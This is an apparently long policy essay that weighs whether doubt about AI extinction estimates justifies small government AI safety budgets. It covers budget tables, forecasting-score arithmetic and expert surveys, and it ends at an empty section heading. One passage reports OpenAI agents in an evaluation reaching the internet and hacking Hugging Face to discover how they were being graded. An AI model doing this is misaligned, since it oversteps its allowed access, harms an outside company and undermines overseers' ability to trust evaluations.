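# Whether doubt about extinction probabilities justifies small government AI safety budgets

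## What governments spend and how doubt is said to justify it

Several governments pay public bodies to test advanced AI systems for severe risks or to fund research on making such systems safe. These risks include AI helping people with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems acting outside human control. Some researchers also fear that AI could cause human extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans, or another existential catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future.

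Surveys, forecasting tournaments and individual researchers have produced probabilities of human extinction from AI, some of them well above 1%. Governments routinely spend millions of dollars to prevent a single expected death, so even a small probability of losing everyone seems to justify large sums. Yet government AI safety budgets are very small. Some defend them on the grounds that the probabilities are too unreliable and contested to guide public spending. Critics reply that even heavily discounted probabilities would justify spending much more.

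### Current budgets

The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests the most capable AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the budget papers use the older name. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. About a third of that is borrowed and temporary.

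Next year's figure is unsettled. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reports that $20 million is the most the House Appropriations Committee allows in such bills, and the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million. The administration has asked for $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes adding $16 million to a base of $11 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the total at $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase from a level before inflation adjustments. A draft of the spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, stamped 12 November 2026, was still awaiting the committee's markup.

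Britain spends much more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their public release and advises policymakers. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Over four years, that is £60 million a year, or about $80 million. Consistent with that, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. If AISI spends the new money over three or four years, its annual budget rises to £90–100 million.

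Britain's total depends on what counts as "AI safety". Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Together with the addition for AISI, that comes to £160 million of new money. The same Budget contains £165 million for AI and biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence. Including those, the new money comes to £455 million. Most of the extra would protect the country from attackers and pathogens. That might also help against an AI system out of control, but it is different from research on how to keep such a system under control.

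The clearest figures for the European Union are for staff. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units handling compliance and the risks of the most advanced models together employ 71 people and should gain about 40 posts in 2027. At an assumed €150,000 a year per employee, including overheads, the whole office costs about €21 million a year and the safety unit about €6 million. This rough estimate leaves out any contracts for outside testing.

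Yearly GDP is roughly $31 trillion for the United States, £3 trillion for Britain and €19 trillion for the EU. The sums compare with GDP as follows.

| Body | Yearly sum | Per million of GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026, including the loan | $15 million | $0.48 | 0.00005% |
| CAISI under the House bill | $20 million | $0.65 | 0.00006% |
| CAISI under the 2027 request | $27 million | $0.87 | 0.00009% |
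| AISI, 2025 settlement | about £60 million | £20 | 0.002% |
| AISI with the 2026 addition | £90–100 million | £30–33 | 0.003% |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million, if spent in one year | £13 | 0.001% |
| European AI Office, all staff | about €21 million (estimate) | €1.10 | 0.0001% |

Britain, then, was already spending about forty times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy before the latest increase. Both sums are small in absolute terms. CAISI costs about four cents a year per American, and AISI's 2025 settlement comes to just under £1 a year per British resident.

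### What the figures leave out

The largest gap in the American spending figures is probably work inside the security agencies. CAISI leads a taskforce on AI and national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members, which include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They bring their own specialists and equipment to joint tests on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, and CAISI's $10 million covers none of this. Some of the work is presumably classified, so outsiders have no good way to tell how much it adds.

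General AI research is a second omission, and the sums are far larger. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is more than 300 times CAISI's funding for the year. Money for using AI in science should not count as safety spending, but the boundary is sometimes unclear. Congress gave NIST $55 million last year for AI research and measurement, of which only $10 million was for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Better ways to measure an AI system's reliability help both people worried about catastrophe and people who only want a working product.

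Companies also spend their own money on safety, through internal research and testing and sometimes through public projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory, twice the £100 million the government is putting in, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. According to the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Britain's Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under control, has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Such sums belong in a measure of what society as a whole spends, but they are little evidence of what a government has chosen to do.

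Regulation adds very little to government spending. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their makers and apply sanctions, with maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the OECD. Companies bear most of the cost of complying. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two of Anthropic's models. This was far more forceful than anything CAISI can do, and it cost the Treasury almost nothing. CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. A government could in principle take extinction very seriously and regulate hard, yet budget very little for AI safety.

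The table's figures are also too high in one respect, because they include money that does not go towards preventing a catastrophe. The administration's request for CAISI includes $5 million for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", and the European AI Office has units for robotics and for innovation. The part of each budget that bears on extinction is smaller than the total, perhaps much smaller, and no government publishes it separately.

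### How a government puts a price on risk

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. It uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. In the United States, the VSL is about $10 million or more. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the worth of any particular person. Suppose each of 100,000 drivers would pay $100 for a crash barrier that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the barrier would prevent one death among them, so their VSL is $10 million. A highway agency that uses this figure should build the barrier if it costs less than $10 million.

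The agency does not know whether anyone will actually hit the barrier. It relies on expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The same sum works for a disaster that will probably never happen. For a catastrophe that would kill a country's whole population:

benefit of a programme = population × VSL × fall in the probability of catastrophe

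In the United States, which has about 340 million people, a programme that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million would prevent 340 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the benefit is $3.4 billion. This figure includes only American deaths and gives no weight to the generations that would never be born.

Doubt about published estimates affects the last term. For example, a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk of catastrophe lowers the probability by one in a million. An official who distrusts the 1% and uses 0.1% instead has applied a tenfold reliability discount, meaning a reduction made because the source or method of an estimate is doubtful. If the programme still removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, its benefit falls to $340 million. The one ten-thousandth is an invented figure for the programme's effectiveness, which nobody has measured for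 AI safety spending. If the true figure is zero, the benefit is zero however likely the catastrophe is.

### The sceptical defence

With the pieces in place, the case for small budgets looks like this:

1. Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction are unreliable. There are no past cases of the event to count, and the estimates rest largely on personal judgement.
2. The estimates are contested, and they come from a group that does not represent expert or official opinion.
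3. A government may therefore give such estimates little weight when it sets budgets.
4. So small government budgets for AI safety are reasonable.

The first premise, about evidence, and the second, about people, are both reasons for distrust, but either can be false while the other is true. A representative panel of experts could still be guessing, and an unrepresentative group might have noticed something everyone else has missed. A better survey would help with the second problem but do almost nothing for the first.

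The third premise, about how public bodies ought to behave, has some merit. A treasury that accepted every stated probability would have to give money to anyone who described a large enough disaster. Taxpayers can also reasonably expect a government to spend on grounds it could defend to people other than those who produced the estimates. But the word "little" is too vague, because tenfold and millionfold discounts both give an estimate little weight. In the example above, the first leaves a benefit of $340 million and the second leaves $3,400.

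The argument therefore needs a further premise, which is that the expected benefit of a larger budget, after the discount and given what the extra money would achieve, is less than its cost. Doubt about the probabilities cannot establish this alone, because it also depends on how effective the spending would be. As outsiders to the Treasury's calculations, it seems to us that a sceptic could well have a stronger case on effectiveness.

 

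Doubt about extinction can justify a small budget only if the nearer dangers these bodies also work on don't justify a larger one. NIST's request for CAISI cites cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the study of Chinese models, and gives no probability of extinction. Someone who put that probability at zero could still think $15 million is too little for testing whether a commercial AI model helps people build weapons.

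Finally, a defence of small budgets needs a figure, and this argument doesn't provide one. It could equally justify CAISI's $15 million, the $27 million that the administration wants, or about $600 million a year, which is Britain's budget scaled up to the size of the American economy.

### Justifying a budget and explaining it

People who hold this view sometimes say that small budgets "reflect" doubt about the probabilities. This can mean that doubt justifies the budgets, because spending this little is sensible when the estimates are so weak. It can also mean that doubt explains the budgets, in that officials and legislators spend this little because they distrust the estimates.

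Whether doubt explains a small budget and whether that budget is justified are separate questions. Imagine a town with no flood wall. If the council never discussed floods, and a later survey finds that the river could not have reached the houses, the lack of a wall was justified, though doubt did not produce it. If the council instead voted against building a wall because it distrusted an engineer's sound forecast, doubt explains the decision without justifying it.

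The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the first means assessing the quality of the estimates, the right size of the discount and the effect of extra money, and legislators' motives are irrelevant. Testing the second requires records of the requests, hearings, votes and rules that shaped budgets. For example, FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to the House bill to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, attributes the failure of such amendments to the committee's spending ceiling. These explanations differ, but neither mentions distrust of extinction estimates. Such distrust could still have played a part, since a legislator who thought extinction likely might have fought the ceiling harder.

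## The argument that extinction probabilities lack evidence

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out the first premise in detail. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, though not to people making them as an academic exercise or to companies using them. They object because a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster. A forecaster could count similar past cases, work the probability out from a theory, or rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that only judgement is available for extinction from AI, and that it isn't good enough.

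### Past cases and theories

Insurers price a driver's policy by looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the insurer estimates the probability of a new one. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimated probability by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in political forecasting. As of 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so anyone forecasting a Greek exit had to decide whether it was most like a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

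Narayanan and Kapoor think the reference classes proposed for extinction from AI are hopeless. These include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of them bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans and whether people will lose control of it. The choice of class also largely determines the estimate. Species that humans wiped out suggest a high probability, while past inventions suggest a very low one, and no data can settle which comparison is right.

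Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls along a regular curve as the death toll rises. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will kill everyone in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover a thousandfold range of deaths and the extrapolation goes about ten-millionfold beyond it. If the curve bends down slightly, the true figure could be 1,000 times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and the systems responsible are not the future ones that people fear.

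A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. A poker player, for example, can work out the chance of a flush from the make-up of the deck. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, asteroid impacts are the one existential risk that can be estimated in a similar way. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This is an extrapolation too, but physics gives a reason to trust it. Even so, titotal points out that nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect an asteroid it had seen coming.

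Nothing like this exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern AI. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a human would need about as many computations as a human brain, then make further assumptions to estimate that number. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

Splitting the problem into steps requires a probability for each one, so the result is less rigorous than it looks. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and the stages were probably linked, so a candidate who survived the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake and so underestimate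 the risk.

### Personal judgement

Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger presumably knows as much about the relevant systems as anyone, but nobody can check this estimate the way they could check an insurer's.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard extinction probabilities as guesses. They point to a 2022 tournament in which the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in short-range forecasting. The wording of a question can change estimates even more. In a survey that titotal cites, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI was 2% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave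 examples of rare events.

Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, has defended putting probabilities on events without precedent, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one example. The website's forecasters collectively gave the invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, 13 days before it happened, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. The example supports forecasting, but it is weak evidence that extinction can be forecast, because wars between neighbours have a long history, foreign governments could watch the troops gather, and the question had an answer within weeks.

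Hickman's better point is that people understand words like "unlikely" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor inadvertently provide an example. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, claimed to be a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%, and they comment that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. Their own threshold for optimism must therefore be around 0.015%, and no adjective would have conveyed that.

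Putting numbers on beliefs can also show that they are inconsistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million, and who gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. The mistake is Hickman's, but it supports Hickman's case, because nobody would have noticed it in a statement that extinction was "very unlikely" and would become "less unlikely" after an attack. However, consistent numbers can still be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and a cost-benefit analysis needs numbers that are roughly right.

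### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record may not support an estimate the forecaster can't explain, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. If someone who predicts elections well says that aliens will land within a year, their election record is no reason to believe it. They also argue that a forecaster who greatly exaggerates small probabilities can still have an excellent record, because the usual scoring methods penalize this error very little.

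Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that F would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's fault from a record of forecasts.

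The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For an event with a true probability of 0.5%, F scores about 0.005 more than G if the event doesn't happen. If it does, F scores 0.69 less, because G gave it twice the probability. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, F's average lead is about 0.0015. Across all events with true probabilities below 1%, the average lead is about 0.0025. Only one event in 100 has a true probability that low, and F and G give the same forecast on all the others, so F's lead per event is about 0.000025.

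Luck can easily hide such a small lead. The number of forecasts needed is roughly

number of forecasts = 2.7 × variance of the gap ÷ (average gap)²

where the gap is F's score minus G's on one forecast, and 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance.

The size of the variance depends on a detail of the example, which is that F and G forecast *different* sets of events. One of them may get more of the difficult questions, or have worse luck with coin-flips, and this has nothing to do with G's floor. Each forecaster's score has a variance of about 0.25, so the gap has a variance of about 0.5, and the formula gives about 2 billion forecasts. (Narayanan and Kapoor's 100 million leaves out constant factors.)

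If F and G forecast the *same* events, as people in a tournament usually do, their scores are identical on 99 events in 100, whatever the difficulty or outcome. The variance of the gap falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, which equals the average gap, so the formula gives 2.7 ÷ 0.000025, or about 108,000 forecasts. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the average gap and its variance are both about 0.0025, and about 1,080 forecasts are enough.

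The figure of 0.0025 comes from averaging over the small probabilities. If the true probability is *u* × 1%, with *u* between 0 and 1, F's expected lead is about 0.01 × (1 − *u* + *u* ln *u*), and the expected square of the gap is about 0.01 × *u*(ln *u*)². Each averages to 0.01 ÷ 4. The same method works for the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0.

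| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

These counts rely on a bell-curve approximation for the total score, which is rough when so few of the events happen. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 instead of 1,080, and 140,000 instead of 108,000.

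Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. A purpose-built test could therefore detect exaggerated small probabilities, though they are hard to detect in ordinary records because those contain few questions about very unlikely events.

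Such a test would not solve the reference-class problem. It could only use questions whose answers become known, perhaps about bank failures, coups and floods. A good score would be useful evidence that a forecaster does not generally inflate small probabilities, and a bad score would be a reason to give all their forecasts less weight. But neither result would show whether the forecaster understands how a highly capable AI would behave or whether people could control it. F and G also know the true probabilities from the start, whereas nobody knows the true probability of extinction.

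Skill at forecasting AI progress might carry over better to forecasting extinction. Hickman suggests giving more weight to people who have been right about the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, but warn that the questions often replace a vague idea with a narrow one. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. A good record on milestones is a reason to trust someone's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of the chance that it will kill everyone.

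### Reasons to expect overestimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who believe it. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, so people already worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. These initial beliefs persist because there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind. A published median can then anchor later estimates.

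titotal adds a mistake that feels like modesty. Asked about a supervolcano eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, an imaginary friend says that 99% confidence against it would be arrogant, and settles on 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend is out by a factor of 700. But titotal also lists biases that push the other way. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them.

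Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is weaker than their other reasons. They argue that scoring rules reward caution, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. An uncertain forecaster should therefore report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more accurately that the best report is the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The middle value is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.22%, about 22 times higher. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, because most of the expected deaths come from the possibility that the risk is high. The scoring rule has therefore not inflated the answer, although the forecaster's range may still be worthless.

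The remaining reasons are plausible, but none of them includes an estimate of how large the effect is. Selection might double the typical estimate or multiply it by 1,000, and the argument would be the same in either case.

### Confidence in a low risk

If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can be sure that it is small. Several readers made this objection in comments under the 2024 essay, in response to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. If the probability of extinction is unknowable, it is also hard to know which policies raise it.

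The objection is right about confident claims in either direction, but ignorance doesn't make a high probability reasonable. Nobody has a reference class for aliens landing next year, yet governments aren't wrong to ignore the possibility. As titotal observes, people are often sure that something won't happen without being able to put a number on it. So a sceptic can consistently reject every published estimate and still think extinction very unlikely. But the sceptic needs a reason to treat AI like the aliens, and the unreliability of the estimates isn't one. Several companies, by contrast, are trying to build AI more capable than humans, and some of their own staff are frightened of it.

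Narayanan and Kapoor do give such reasons in a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, with people and institutions staying in control. They also expect that an AI that dangerously misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. But their view of catastrophe is fairly relaxed. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

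This forecast may be correct, but it concerns an unprecedented technology and rests on analogies and judgement, so many of the doubts about Hubinger's 10% also apply to it. An official who fully accepts the 2024 essay should therefore accept the 2025 one only tentatively.

Recent events have tested part of this argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The incident was very far from extinction, but it happened during testing, when faulty systems are supposed to fail harmlessly. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the wider alarm by arguing that alignment,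 the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, cannot ensure safety alone. They want it backed by human oversight, monitoring, better defences and plans for recovery. They did not directly address Hubinger's figure.

### Restricting freedom and spending money

Part of the case against using these probabilities is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. On this view, the government would have to justify the restriction to the people who would lose access, and it could not do so with a probability that nobody can explain.

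A research grant, on the other hand, doesn't stop anyone from building or publishing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this distinction themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*, where their example of a policy that restricts freedom is requiring licences to develop certain models, and their example of one that doesn't is funding defences against AI risks. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, supports the same distinction. It calls measures "extraordinary" if they act on anticipated harms, burden people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypass the normal process of government. Money that a legislature votes for safety research may fit the first description, but not the other two.

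Governments use taxes to fund opera houses and particle accelerators, which many reasonable taxpayers would rather not pay for. Someone could argue that all public spending limits freedom because taxes are compulsory, but if reasonable disagreement were enough to block spending, little of it would survive. The European AI Office is a mixed case, since some of its budget pays for enforcing rules, and the objection applies to those rules but not to staff salaries.

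The more modest demand, that officials be able to explain what they do, does apply to budgets. Officials can easily justify a small budget by saying "we don't know how dangerous this is, and we want to find out," which most taxpayers could follow. That explanation becomes less convincing as the sum grows. At $100 billion a year, officials would have to explain why the money shouldn't go to hospitals instead, and for that they would need something close to the disputed probabilities.

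The argument about bias is also weaker when applied to spending instead of restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they don't discuss this possibility because they find the reasons for it less persuasive and put the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That burden of proof doesn't apply to decisions about how much to spend, and possible underestimates then deserve as much attention as overestimates.

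### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should act, and they recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also accept much of the arithmetic used by advocates of larger budgets. Even without counting future generations, they write, a 1% risk of a catastrophe that threatens billions of lives would imply increasing spending by orders of magnitude, and perhaps stopping AI development. They offer this as a warning about the consequences of trusting an estimate with no method behind it. Their disagreement with those advocates is therefore mostly about whether anyone can justify the 1% estimate.

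Their later work, *AI as Normal Technology*, goes further in supporting spending. It calls for early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and more funding for research on AI's risks. One of its arguments also supports research, perhaps more strongly than they intended. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled the matter. If research can similarly show whether the danger from AI exists, a government that distrusts today's estimates has a good reason to fund it.

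By 2026 they were urging governments to "invest heavily" in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they propose AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They blame weak state capacity in the United States for the lack of such investment so far.

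Most of this money would not go to AI safety bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relabelling existing dangers such as bioterrorism as AI risks and then prioritising measures aimed at AI. A legislator could therefore cite them to justify keeping CAISI small while spending much more on cyber defence and biosecurity. Britain's latest Budget, which adds money for biosecurity and cyber defence, is closer to their advice than a small budget for everything would be.

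## Whose probabilities they are and how well they have done

The sceptical defence also assumes that the people who publish extinction probabilities don't represent expert or official opinion. On expert opinion, several surveys and one large forecasting tournament show who gave which figure, and some of the forecasters now have a track record to check.

### The 2026 expert panel

The newest large set of figures is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports one wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel is a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. It had 339 experts at its launch, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would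 cause a global catastrophe, which the survey defined as the death of over 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

They answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed roughly 30% of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the slow scenario and about 67% in the rapid one.

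A single overall estimate also requires the probability of rapid progress, which the panel has not quite supplied. In 2025 the experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say by 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Using 23% as a probability anyway, and counting every other case as slow, gives a catastrophe risk of about 0.3% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. Combining medians like this is rough, but it gives the order of magnitude.

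Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts for the worst outcomes, but in the same wave they gave higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

### Earlier results

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question had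 no deadline. It also included disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, so the 5% is a probability of existential catastrophe, and the figure for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They made forecasts, explained them, and then argued in teams, with cash prizes for useful explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. They defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

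| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
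| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | no date | 5% |
| 11 worried experts, 2023 follow-up study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 follow-up study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
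| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| American public, answering in percentages | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
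| American public, answering in odds | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |

The two tournament groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the AI experts' is 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is only eight times as high, and for a catastrophe killing 10% of people by 2100, it is less than six times as high.

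The tournament also allows a rough conversion of the 2026 panel's catastrophe figures into extinction figures. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. If those shares still hold, the panel's 2% and 10% correspond to extinction probabilities of about 0.4–0.5% and 2–2.5%. For 2030 the shares were much smaller, 1% and 6%, so even the rapid scenario would imply an extinction probability of at most about 0.06% by then.

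None of these medians describes a consensus. In the tournament, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, and seven people answered zero.

### Who takes part

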